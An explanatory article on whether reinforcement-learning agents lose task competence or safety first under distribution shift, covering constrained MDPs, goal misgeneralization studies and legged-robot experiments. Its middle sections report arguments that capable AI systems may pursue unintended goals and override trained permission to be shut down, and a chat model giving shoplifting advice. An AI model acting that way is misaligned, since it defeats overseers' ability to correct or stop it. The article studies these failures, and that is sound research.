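# Does task competence fail before safety, or together with it, when conditions change?

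## What would it mean for competence or safety to fail first?

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to raise that score. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs and robots that walk or grasp, and as part of training language models. They usually want the agent to do its job without causing harm. Training can achieve both, at least in conditions like those the agent was trained in. In other conditions, the agent may fail at its job, cause harm, or do both.

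A common claim is that safety fails first, meaning that an agent in unfamiliar conditions still gets things done after it has stopped keeping to its designers' limits. If so, unfamiliar conditions produce capable agents without restraint, and designers need safeguards that do not depend on what the agent has learned. If agents tend to lose competence first, or lose competence and safety together, they will typically stall or crash, which calls for different remedies. The answer depends on the definitions of "safety", "competence" and "first", which can each be defined in several ways.

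### A delivery robot, its reward and its cost

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels across a warehouse to a loading bay. The state $s_t$ of the warehouse at time step $t$ includes the robot's position and speed, the positions of the shelves, and the people walking about. The robot's policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns sensor readings into an action $a_t$, which consists of a speed and a steering angle. In current systems the policy is a neural network. The policy is trained to increase the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, which is 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 at all other times. The cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ records harm, and is 1 for every time step in which the robot touches a person or a shelf and 0 otherwise.

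A designer could simply subtract the cost from the reward, but would then have to decide how many parcels one collision is worth. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formal setting of safe reinforcement learning, avoids that decision. It asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

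Here $P$ is the dynamics, the probability of each next state given the present state and action. ("Markov" means that this probability does not depend on anything earlier than the present state.) The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later events less weight. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes, each of which is one run from start to finish, and $d$ is the cost budget. The problem is to find the policy that delivers the most parcels among all policies whose average collision cost stays within $d$. The limit on collisions is a safety constraint, a limit on harm that the designer states separately from the reward. Task competence is the robot's ability to reach the goal that the reward describes, and experimenters measure it by success rate or total reward.

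A common way of solving the problem is to train on $r-\lambda c$, raising the coefficient $\lambda$ when the average cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the average cost is below the budget. This produces a single network, in which the same parameters make the robot steer well and keep clear of people. Unless the designers add a separate safety component, no part of the system enforces the constraint independently.

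Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. It can change what the robot observes, as when new lamps in the warehouse make the camera images look different. It can also change the dynamics, as when the floor is wet and the robot slides further after braking. Both averages in the formula refer to the training dynamics $P$, so the formula guarantees neither the reward nor the cost on a wet floor. The best policy on dry concrete may deliver nothing there, and a policy that kept within the cost budget in training may exceed it many times over. The CMDP thus gives no reason to expect the reward to fall before the cost exceeds its budget, or the reverse. Any regular order must come from what training does to the policy, or from the particular tasks and constraints.

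### The asymmetry claim and the reasons for it

The asymmetry claim is that safety constraints fail earlier or more severely than task competence under distribution shift. If it is true, the warehouse robot would still deliver nearly every parcel on the wet floor but would begin to clip people's ankles.

One reason safety might fail first is that feedback from the world helps a model correct faults in its competence more than faults in its aims. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay from the AI company Goodfire AI, illustrates this with an invented case. Suppose a model has accidentally learned from its training data to start the answer to any logarithm problem with the digit 2. This habit produces code that does not run or a bridge simulation that makes no sense, so a capable model can trace the fault and drop the habit without help from its trainers. Now suppose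 that training meant to instil kindness has also left a tendency to make users psychologically dependent. Nothing in the outside world shows the model that this is an error, so whether the model changes it depends on its existing aims, which are what went wrong. The essay describes the same pattern in people, who try to calm themselves when adrenaline, which evolved for dangers such as tigers, spoils a mathematics test, but who feel no urge to stop using contraception in order to have more descendants.

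The same essay adds that almost any demanding training task makes a model more capable, even one that the engineers set up wrongly. A team that means to train on weather data but loads Spanish Wikipedia by mistake will still get a model that knows more than before. By contrast, a model can learn good values only from feedback that refers to those values, and every flaw in that feedback affects what it learns.

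How far the feedback argument applies to a robot depends on two conditions. First, the agent must keep learning, or at least reasoning about its mistakes, while it is in use. A policy with fixed weights and no memory of past runs corrects neither its driving nor its caution. Second, breaking the constraint must not affect anything the agent tracks. Human values fit this condition far better than collision avoidance does, because a collision slows the robot and trips a bump sensor, so the robot can learn to avoid collisions from the same physical feedback it uses to learn steering. The argument is therefore strong for a language model under a vague duty of care and weak for a robot arm under a limit on contact force.

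A second supporting argument is that skill can serve many goals. Nate Soares, a researcher who is pessimistic about whether developers will learn to control very capable AI in time, compares general ability to an attractor well, a basin into which many paths lead. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate belief and effective planning because those lessons share a simple logical structure. The lessons don't determine what the planning is for, however, and he sees no comparable basin that draws a system's goals towards the ones its designers prefer. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good conduct does not.

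Soares then argues that ability weakens constraints, which already lack support. He imagines a company that trains its systems in video games to let certain characters switch them off and to avoid stripping the landscape of resources. The training works, and the company concludes that the problem was easy. But once a system can plan well in the wider world, being switched off would obstruct almost any plan, and Soares expects the system's general skill at removing obstacles to override its trained reflex to permit shutdown.

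Soares makes this prediction about machines much more capable than a warehouse robot, and only if their abilities generalize very well. His main evidence is one historical case, human evolution. He also says that good behaviour from systems that haven't reached that point would not reassure him. Experiments on robots can therefore hardly support or refute his version of the claim, but they can test the broader version, which extends the same expectation to learned agents in general.

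### Skills that outlive their goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) supports the second argument experimentally by distinguishing two kinds of failure under shift. In a capability generalization failure, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. It gets stuck, wanders or runs into things. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended goal. Training rewarded one objective $R$, but in the new conditions the agent behaves as though it were maximizing a different objective $R'$ and scores badly on $R$.

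A low score alone does not tell these apart, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first expression treats the path as produced by something seeking a reward $R$, and averages over all candidate rewards with prior weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$. The second treats it as the output of a fixed mechanical rule $d$ (unrelated to the cost budget). If the score is low and the goal-seeking explanation is on average more probable, the test classifies the failure as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 by 20 grid with walkers they built by hand, comparing the negative log-probability of each explanation, where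 lower means more probable. For a walker that always went to where the goal used to be, the figures were 14.1 as a goal-seeker and 30 as a mechanism, so the test classified it as a goal-seeker. For a walker that mostly moved at random, they were 72 and 69, so the test classified it as a mechanism. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

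In their main experiments, they therefore watched what trained agents did. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran the levels skilfully, but they generally went straight past the coin to the right-hand end. In every training level, "move right" and "get the coin" had led to the same place, and the agents had learned the simpler of the two. As a check, the experimenters made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

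When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. Such a small change is not always enough. In a maze game from the same paper, the agents had to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the upper right corner during training. They kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was made quite large.

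CoinRun is awkward evidence for the asymmetry claim. The enemies and obstacles are the nearest thing in the game to a safety constraint, and the agent still avoided them after the shift, while its score on the stated task collapsed. Taken literally, this is competence failing while safety holds. Those who cite the experiment in support of the claim read it more abstractly. They argue that general skill survived but the designers' intention did not, and that a safety constraint is also an intention. Extending the result from goals to constraints requires assuming that training ties constraints to behaviour as loosely as it tied the coin. This was plainly not true of the enemies in CoinRun, because an agent that ran into them never reached the coin, so avoiding them was part of the skill. The assumption seems more plausible for a constraint that an agent can break and still finish the job.

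How Langosco and colleagues counted failures also limits what we can conclude about safety. Their category "failure of capability" includes both agents that died, which is an accident, and agents that got stuck, which is harmless. They also measured that category on levels like the training levels, but measured goal misgeneralization on the altered ones. They don't report how often enemies killed an agent after the shift.

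In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to learning systems of any kind and added the requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. Their leading example shows both kinds of failure in one agent, which moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that takes a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot skilfully around every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs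 included its past rewards. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that it would usually have scored by standing still or moving at random.

Whether competence or safety fails first in this agent depends on the shift, since the same trained network became harmless and useless under one shift but skilled and damaging under another.

The other cases in the same paper do not all show the same pattern. In a grid game, agents earn a point for each apple and lose one whenever a monster catches them, and they can pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. The agent kept gathering shields even after the monsters were gone and shields were useless, and it collected fewer apples as a result. The 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher behaved similarly when Shah and colleagues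 prompted it with sums that each contained two unknowns. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked an unnecessary question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was.

A third game, about felling trees, fits the asymmetry claim more closely. Trees grow back more slowly the fewer are left, so the best policy is to hold back when they are scarce. As the agent learned to chop faster, it usually broke this limit and felled every tree. The loss of the trees then ruined its task performance too, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint.

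The example that would best fit the claim is also the most doubtful. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few such questions, so the model's helpfulness generalized to them but its harmlessness did not. They also note that OpenAI had told the people rating answers during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness. The training may therefore have rewarded this kind of answer, in which case nothing failed to generalize. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the collection shows that it is possible but gives little idea of how common it is.

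### Reasons to expect the opposite order

One direct reply to the feedback argument is that developers train on judgements of harm as well as measures of skill, so a model loses score for breaking a limit during training just as surely as for failing at the task. Developers also put great effort into producing data that describe safe conduct. The pressure towards safety might therefore be about as strong as the pressure towards competence. Defenders of the asymmetry claim answer that this training rewards whatever raters approve of, and that a model can earn approval by seeming harmless. Their objection is serious when harm is hard for raters to see, but weak when harm is easy to measure, as with a robot that has a sensor to count collisions.

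Another reply is that competence takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, while a constraint may need only a pointer to something the agent already represents. A robot that steers around people must already register where they are, so "stay a metre away from them" adds little for it to learn. If so, a shift that leaves the robot's representation of its surroundings intact also preserves most of what the constraint needs, and a shift that destroys the representation destroys the skill too. Judging is also generally easier than doing. Most people can tell that a dinner has gone wrong, but far fewer can cook a good one. If the same holds for machines, a system's ability to recognize bad outcomes should survive a change in conditions better than its ability to find a way to good ones.

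Sceptics of Soares's argument question whether ability will jump suddenly and come with a goal. If ability grows gradually in each field of use, developers can test their safety methods on slightly weaker systems before relying on those methods. Some capable systems may also have no general goal that a constraint could obstruct. For example, a program can be excellent at laying out computer chips without having any goal that would give it a reason to avoid being turned off.

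The argument most relevant to robots is that an agent that cannot tell whether an action is harmful can assume that it is and refrain, which gives up some reward but keeps the agent within its safety limit. The same caution does not help it complete a task, because an agent that does not know the way to the loading bay gains nothing by assuming the worst about every route. In CMDP terms, the warehouse robot can satisfy its constraint on any floor and under any lighting by standing still, but no single action delivers the parcel in all of those conditions. An agent designed to refrain when uncertain would therefore lose competence before safety.

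That reasoning holds only under certain conditions. The agent has to detect that its surroundings are unfamiliar, and a network can be wrong with high confidence. Stopping also has to be harmless, as it is for a cart in an empty aisle but not for a car in the fast lane. Shah and colleagues discuss a version in which the system defers to a human whenever several trained models disagree, and they warn that requiring all the models to agree may make the system too conservative to be useful. The CMDP formula also does not require a policy to refrain from acting when uncertain, so either the designers build that rule in or it has to emerge from training without being specified.

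Neither side can settle the question from an agent's training performance. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore generalize differently. They conclude that standard testing cannot adequately assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. The point applies to skill as much as to constraints. If two warehouse robots have identical records on dry concrete, one may start missing deliveries on a wet floor while the other starts having collisions, and only runs on the wet floor will show this.

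### Four outcomes and two thresholds

Such runs are informative only if the experimenter records success and harm for the same episode. Every episode then ends in one of four ways:

| | No constraint broken | Constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | safe success | unsafe success |
| **Task not done** | safe failure | unsafe failure |

A delivery robot has a safe success if it delivers its parcel without touching anything, and an unsafe success if it delivers the parcel but bruises someone on the way. It has a safe failure if it halts in an aisle with the parcel still on board, and an unsafe failure if it skids into a shelf and overturns. The asymmetry claim predicts that as the shift grows, safe successes become unsafe successes. With a cautious agent, they would become safe failures instead. They become unsafe failures when a single cause makes the agent both fail the task and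 violate the safety constraint.

The table does not show why an outcome occurred. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal and causes damage along the way is placed in the same cell as one that has lost control of its wheels. If visiting a wrong sphere counts as a breach, the agent that followed the anti-expert belongs in that cell too, although it moved flawlessly. Telling the two kinds of failure apart requires examining the behaviour itself, in the way Langosco and colleagues tried to formalize.

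"First" can now have an exact meaning. Let $\delta$ measure the size of the shift, for example the percentage of floor friction that the water takes away. Let $S(\delta)$ be the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task, and $V(\delta)$ the share in which it breaks a constraint. (Average cost can take the place of $V$ where the size of a violation matters.) Choose a floor $s_{\min}$ for acceptable success and a budget $b$ for acceptable violations. Then

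$$\delta_{\text{task}}=\min\{\delta: S(\delta)<s_{\min}\},\qquad \delta_{\text{safe}}=\min\{\delta: V(\delta)>b\}.$$

Competence fails first if $\delta_{\text{task}}$ is smaller than $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, and safety fails first if it is larger. Joint failure means that both fail at the same degree of shift ($\delta_{\text{task}} = \delta_{\text{safe}}$) and usually in the same episodes.

The order depends on the floor and the budget as well as on the robot. Suppose that tests on progressively wetter floors give these invented figures:

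| Friction lost | Episodes with task done | Episodes with a constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 1% |
| 10% | 95% | 3% |
| 20% | 88% | 6% |
| 30% | 70% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% |

With a success floor of 90 per cent and a violation budget of 10 per cent, competence fails at 20 per cent friction loss and safety at 30, so competence fails first. With a floor of 60 per cent and a budget of 5 per cent, safety fails at 20 and competence at 40, so safety fails first. With a floor of 90 and a budget of 5, both fail at 20. The robot and the data are the same in all three cases. People tend to tolerate many late parcels but very few injuries, which means a low floor and a small budget. That combination makes safety more likely to be found to fail first, before anyone has run a test. There may be good reasons to choose it, but the result then reflects how much harm the designer will accept,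 and is little evidence of any special fragility in what the robot learned.

Comparing proportional changes does not solve the problem. Between the dry floor and 20 per cent friction loss, violations rise sixfold, and so do failures to deliver, from 2 per cent to 12. Safety seems to worsen much more than competence when the rise in violations is compared with the fall in successes, which is only about a tenth, but that comparison sets a count of bad events against a count of good ones.

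Chance and coarse test steps also make the thresholds harder to locate. If the true violation rate is 5 per cent, 100 episodes will usually contain between 1 and 9 violations, so observing 6 against a budget of 5 is very weak evidence that the robot is over budget. A test that changes conditions in steps of 10 per cent cannot separate two thresholds that are closer together than that. The violation rate can also fall as conditions get worse. If the floor is so slippery that the robot's wheels spin and it cannot leave its dock, it touches nobody and the rate returns to zero. Similarly, an episode that ends early may have a low total cost because there was less time for cost to accumulate.

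Even perfect measurements of $S$ and $V$ don't show how the two combine in individual runs. Suppose two agents each do 100 runs under the same shift. Each completes the task in 50 runs and breaks no constraint in 50 runs, so a report that gives only averages would rate them equal.

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
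| Second agent | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The first agent either completes the task and keeps the constraint or fails at both, which is pure joint failure. The second agent breaks a constraint every time it completes the task. It has 50 of these unsafe successes, the danger described in the asymmetry claim, while the first agent has none.

Average task success and average safety give a better estimate of how often an agent achieves both when the two averages are high. If $p$ is the share of runs with the task done and $q$ the share with no constraint broken, the share of safe successes must lie between $\max(0,\,p+q-1)$ and $\min(p,q)$. For the robot on the dry floor, with $p=0.98$ and $q=0.99$, the range is only 97 to 98 per cent. With both at one half, it widens to 0 to 50 per cent, so the averages are almost no help. An agent reaches that middle region when a shift has begun to degrade its performance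 badly, which is when the order of failure matters.

The difference also determines what a safeguard can achieve. If a monitor halted each run just before a constraint broke, the first agent would keep all 50 of its successes and its accidents would become harmless stops, but the second agent would never complete the task again.

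## When a robot falls under new dynamics, has safety failed too?

A walking robot usually fails by falling over, which ends the task and may also damage the robot or hurt someone nearby. Competence and safety fail together if designers count the fall as breaking a safety constraint, but competence fails first if they count it only as an unfinished walk. Neither reading supports the asymmetry claim, which predicts that robots will keep walking while they break a safety constraint. Testing that claim requires constraints that a robot can break without falling, such as a cap on joint torque. In one 2025 experiment, a real four-legged robot kept walking while it broke a safety constraint, but competence and safety failed together on a real car.

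### Why a new floor or load brings a robot down

The A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped made by the company Unitree, is a good example of how a fall begins. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a policy that senses the A1's joint positions and speeds, the tilt of its body and which feet are touching the ground. A hundred times a second, the policy outputs a target angle $\hat q$ for each of the 12 joints. A simple feedback controller converts each target into a motor torque:

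$$\tau = K_p(\hat q-q)-K_d\,\dot q.$$

Here $q$ is the joint's actual angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. The gain $K_p$ acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and $K_d$ damps the motion. A joint at rest produces torque only if it is away from its target, so the policy has to learn to aim past the angle it needs, by an amount that depends on the load. On the real A1, $K_p$ was 55, so a knee that has to supply an extra 5.5 newton-metres of torque sags another 0.1 radian, about 6 degrees.

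A policy trained without that load does not aim far enough. The body rides lower than it did in training, so the swinging foot hits the ground early and the leg takes weight before its joints are in position. Weak motors cause similar trouble because the joints reach their targets late. Low friction instead limits how hard a foot can push sideways. The limit is the foot's load times the friction coefficient, so a foot carrying 30 newtons can push with up to 30 newtons when the coefficient is 1, but only 6 when it is 0.2. If the policy's action requires more, the foot slides and the body does not get the push it needs to stay upright.

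The policy detects the tilt and the sagging knee and responds with corrections, but it learned the size and timing of its corrections from the training dynamics. If a correction is too small or too late, the next step starts from a worse posture, and after a few steps the robot can't reach any foothold that would bring its body back over its feet.

The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains the policy across many simulated variants of the dynamics so that it works under the real one. In rapid motor adaptation (RMA), Kumar and colleagues varied friction, payload and motor strength this way, then added a second network. They reasoned that the gap between the movement a policy commands and the movement the joints make depends on the load and the floor. The second network uses the last half second of movement to estimate a short summary of the conditions, which the policy uses to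 adjust its targets.

### What happened when the dynamics changed

Kumar and colleagues loaded the real A1 with increasing weights and ran five trials at each setting. With the manufacturer's own controller, the robot began to sag at 8 kilograms and eventually fell. RMA carried up to 12 kilograms, the robot's own weight, with a high success rate. With RMA's second network switched off, the robot could not move forward under more than 8 kilograms, but it rarely fell. Whether an overloaded robot fell or just stopped moving forward therefore depended on the controller as well as the load.

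The simulation tests used conditions slightly beyond the training ranges and changed them during the run. RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 62.4 per cent for plain domain randomization and 52.1 per cent for RMA without its second network.

In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) measured constraint violations separately from success. They trained policies for Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motors should not exceed 3 newton-metres of torque. During training, each violation could cut off all future reward, with a probability that grew with the size of the violation. They tested four trained policies on the real robot, with ten attempts each at four obstacles.

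| Training method | Average success | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task defined by reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Task defined by constraints | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Gait rules enforced on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The reward-trained policies kept to the torque limit almost all the time on the real obstacles, but they were less reliable at crossing them. On stairs approached sideways, they succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of attempts and exceeded the limit 0.3 per cent of the time. They often failed because the robot refused to go. The policies whose task was defined by constraints succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts on those stairs and exceeded the limit 1.8 per cent of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that this version was more willing to try unsafe movements to do the task. The third version did worse on both measures, because a rule such as keeping the body level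 conflicts with climbing. These results include one case where competence failed while safety held, and another where both suffered. None of the three versions had a high success rate while exceeding the torque limit much of the time.

*Agile But Safe* (2024) counted collisions and timeouts separately for a Go1, another Unitree quadruped, running to a goal among obstacles. In the simulated test, the obstacles were packed more tightly than in most training runs. A fast policy reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of episodes, collided in 21.7 per cent and ran out of time in 1.0 per cent. The experimenters then added a shield, a component that checks a policy's behaviour at run time and overrides it when it predicts harm, here by handing control to a backup policy. Collisions fell to 5.7 per cent, timeouts rose to 15.2 per cent and successes were 79.1 per cent. No episode could count as both a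 collision and a success, so a robot that clipped an obstacle and still reached the goal would not have been recorded as an unsafe success. The experiment therefore could not have confirmed the asymmetry claim.

Training in the same paper normally included random disturbances to the motor torques, to imitate the difference between simulated and real motors. When the experimenters left these out, the real robot hit the ground with its head while running. With them, the system worked on icy snow and under a 12-kilogram load, although the added mass in training had never exceeded 1.5 kilograms. These were demonstrations and did not measure how often the robot would fall.

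More recent work on two-legged robots suggests that a robot can be close to falling even when its success rate in simulation is high. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compared two ways of training a humanoid to cross stairs and gaps, one with a penalty for stepping on edges and one without. Both succeeded in at least 99.8 per cent of simulated attempts on the three terrains that the experimenters later tried on hardware.

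| Terrain | Real success with edge penalty | Real success without it | Foot area landing on the surface in simulation (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| Stairs down | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.67 / 0.50 |
| Deep gap | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.84 / 0.21 |

Ten trials per cell is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 28 successes in 30 and 17 in 30. In simulation, a foot with a fifth of its sole on the surface usually held. On the real robot it could slip, and the paper shows a fall that began on the edge of a stair. The poor footing was measurable before the shift, but task success did not reveal it. If the designers had imposed a minimum landing area as a safety constraint, they would have recorded violations in simulation and falls on hardware. Because they measured it only as a quality of the gait, the same results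 count as a loss of competence.

### Does a fall end the danger?

Many experiments treat a fall only as a failed trial. *TTT-Parkour* (2026), for instance, records a success if the robot crosses the terrain and reaches the end platform without touching the ground or falling, and uses the success rate as its primary metric. This is reasonable if the robot is small, the floor is empty and the motors stop once it is down. A 12-kilogram quadruped whose body drops 28 centimetres releases about 33 joules, but a 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 centimetres releases about 470 and may land on something or someone well outside its footprint.

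*SafeFall* (2025) measured the harm in more than 5,000 simulated humanoid falls, with starting speeds of up to 4 metres per second. It recorded the largest joint torque, blows to protected parts such as the head and hands, and the number of joints pushed past their limits. At impact, the torque on a joint reached 2.47 times its designed maximum. According to the paper, robot joints can typically withstand brief peaks of three to five times their continuous rating. A fall with that much torque would break a constraint set at the designed maximum, but not one set at three times that maximum.

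How experimenters treat their own robots is also evidence about whether a fall is a safety failure. To avoid damaging the hardware, Kumar and colleagues limited the number of methods they tried on the real A1 and stopped after two trials when a method failed drastically. They recorded the falls as task failures in their results tables, but planned the experiment as though falls were accidents. Because they stopped testing the worst controllers early, those controllers also have the fewest recorded falls.

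A fall does not always end the episode. A fallen robot's policy may still be driving its motors, and recent policies can often get the robot up again. *HiFAR* (2025) reports a high recovery rate on surfaces with a friction coefficient as low as 0.2. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a humanoid stood up on slippery ground while carrying a swinging 2.7-kilogram load. The same robot also kept its balance through half a second without motor torque. This matters because a walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop can topple it.

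A robot that can get up after a fall loses little competence, but getting up can itself be hazardous. *ReLoco* (2026) compared three policies for getting a humanoid off the floor from random fallen postures. Its own policy succeeded in 98.3 per cent of attempts, and an existing policy called HoST succeeded in 99.9 per cent. But HoST did more than three times as much mechanical work and reached a higher average peak torque (400 newton-metres against 307), which gives people standing close a reason to prefer ReLoco's policy.

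The third policy imitated a single recorded motion. It got up every time when it started from the recording's first posture, but in only 49.7 per cent of attempts from random postures. Its average peak torque was also lower from random postures, at 343 newton-metres instead of 400, so it was safer there if safety is measured by peak torque alone.

A fall is a task failure in every ordinary walking experiment. Whether it is also a safety failure depends on what surrounds the robot and how hard it lands. It is reasonable to count a heavy humanoid's fall among people as both by default, but counting a light quadruped's fall on a padded floor as a safety violation would exaggerate the harm.

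### What the cost function counts

Whoever writes the cost function decides what counts as a safety failure, sometimes without discussing it. In CaT, a knee touching the ground is a violation that should never happen. In *Agile But Safe*, the backup policy may put the robot's knees on the ground to help it brake before a collision, which would be a violation in that study.

Studies also define a fall differently. *Stop to Decide* (2026), on quadrupeds that inspect buildings and climb stairs, counts as a fall any loss of a stable stance, any contact between the body and the ground or course furniture, and any instability that makes the operator stop the robot at once. A robot can therefore be counted as having fallen even if the operator stops it before it hits anything. Other studies leave severe events out of their main figure. *LoComposition* (2026) reports how often its quadruped exceeded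 soft limits on quantities such as how abruptly its commands change, but excludes violations severe enough to end an episode. A violation rate of this kind measures how gently the robot moved, not how often it failed severely.

Even when a study counts falls explicitly, the percentage it reports can be misleading. *LIVIN* (2026), a test of humanoid navigation in simulated homes, reports falls as a percentage of failed episodes. Suppose a robot fails 20 times in 100 runs, and 10 of those failures are falls. On a harder course it fails 80 times in 100 runs, and 20 of those failures are falls. The number of falls has doubled, but their share of failures has dropped from 50 per cent to 25. *LIVIN* counts collisions separately and treats simultaneous contacts by several parts of the robot as one collision.

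Kumar and colleagues measured several physical quantities for each method, so we can see how the safety ranking changes with the quantity used to measure safety. The first method in the table adapts by trying changes over many runs. The expert is a policy that receives the true friction, load and motor strength, which only a simulator can supply.

| Method | Success | Torque | Ground impact |
|---|---|---|---|
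| Adaptation over many runs | 41.7% | 600 | 4.02 |
| Plain domain randomization | 62.4% | 528 | 4.20 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 500 | 4.27 |
| Expert | 76.2% | 485 | 3.90 |

The more competent methods are also safer when safety is measured by torque. When it is measured by ground impact, the ranking of the first three methods reverses, and the method that fails most often looks safer than RMA. If a study reported only one of these measures, its conclusion about whether competence and safety go together would depend on which one.

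### The robot that fell early and looked safer

When a fall ends the episode, violations are no longer counted. Suppose a robot walks for 1,000 steps on a dry floor and exceeds its torque limit on 25 of them. On a wet floor, it exceeds the limit on 5 steps before falling at step 100, which ends the episode. Its total number of violations has dropped by 80 per cent, from 25 to 5, but its violation rate has doubled, from 0.025 to 0.05 per step.

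A robot that falls early can look safer in any experiment that stops at a fall and adds up the cost. Kumar and colleagues' simulated episodes, for example, last up to 1,000 steps but end early if the body drops or tilts too far. An experimenter who plotted total cost against friction for such a robot could conclude that it became safer as the floor got more slippery, when it only had less time to break the limit.

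The discounted cost in the CMDP formula gives a different answer again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight. If the violations are evenly spread, the long walk has a discounted cost of about 2.5 and the short one about 3.2, so by this measure the robot that fell did worse.

*LOCU* (2026) deals with the problem in simulation by holding the robot's state and reward fixed after a fall until the episode would have ended. One of its constraints limits body tilt to 15 degrees. If the wet-floor robot had been under that constraint and come to rest on its side, it would have exceeded the limit on each of the remaining 900 steps.

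| Way of counting | Walks 1,000 steps | Falls at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total violations | 25 | 5 |
| Violations per step | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Discounted total | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Total with the fallen pose held to step 1,000 | 25 | 905 |

Holding the state removes the benefit of falling early, but it also counts lying still as a violation. A torque limit would give a different result, since a motionless robot might use very little torque and add nothing to the 5.

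The right way to count violations depends on what happens after the robot falls. If nobody restarts it and the fall harmed no one, 5 violations is less harm than 25. But if a worker sets it upright each time, it will have broken the limit 50 times and fallen ten times by the time it has walked 1,000 steps. A warehouse that needs parcels delivered will keep setting the robot upright, so the better guide is the rate of violations per step, together with a separate count of falls.

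Chane-Sane and colleagues report the share of time a robot spends over the torque limit. Early falls don't lower this rate, but hesitating in front of the stairs does, because it adds safe time to the denominator. Part of a hesitant robot's low rate may therefore come from time when it wasn't attempting the task.

### SPiDR and the robots that broke constraints

In most of these results, competence fails alone or together with safety. The clearest exception comes from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which tested policies on a real Go1 quadruped and remote-controlled race car. On both robots, policies trained with plain domain randomization stayed within their cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality.

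Domain randomization extends the CMDP by averaging over simulators. Let $\xi$ stand for one setting of the simulator, such as a particular friction and mass, and let $P_\xi$ be the resulting dynamics. Write $J$ for the expected discounted reward and $C$ for the expected discounted cost. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

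This problem does not include the real dynamics $P^*$. The real cost can exceed the budget because mild simulators offset harsh ones in the average, or because all the simulators share the same error.

A small example from As and colleagues proves this. The numbers here are added for illustration. An agent takes one action and then stays permanently in one of two states. The "active" state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the "idle" state gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the active state is worth 9 in reward and 9 in cost. In every simulator, a bold action leads there with probability 0.6 and a timid one with probability 0.5. In reality the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose the cost budget is 5.4. In simulation the bold action has an expected cost of $9\times0.6=5.4$, which is just within budget, and it earns the most reward, so training selects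 it. In reality its expected cost is 6.3, which is over budget. Its expected reward also rises to 6.3, so the agent does better at its task while it fails on safety. The timid action would have stayed within budget, with an expected cost of exactly 5.4.

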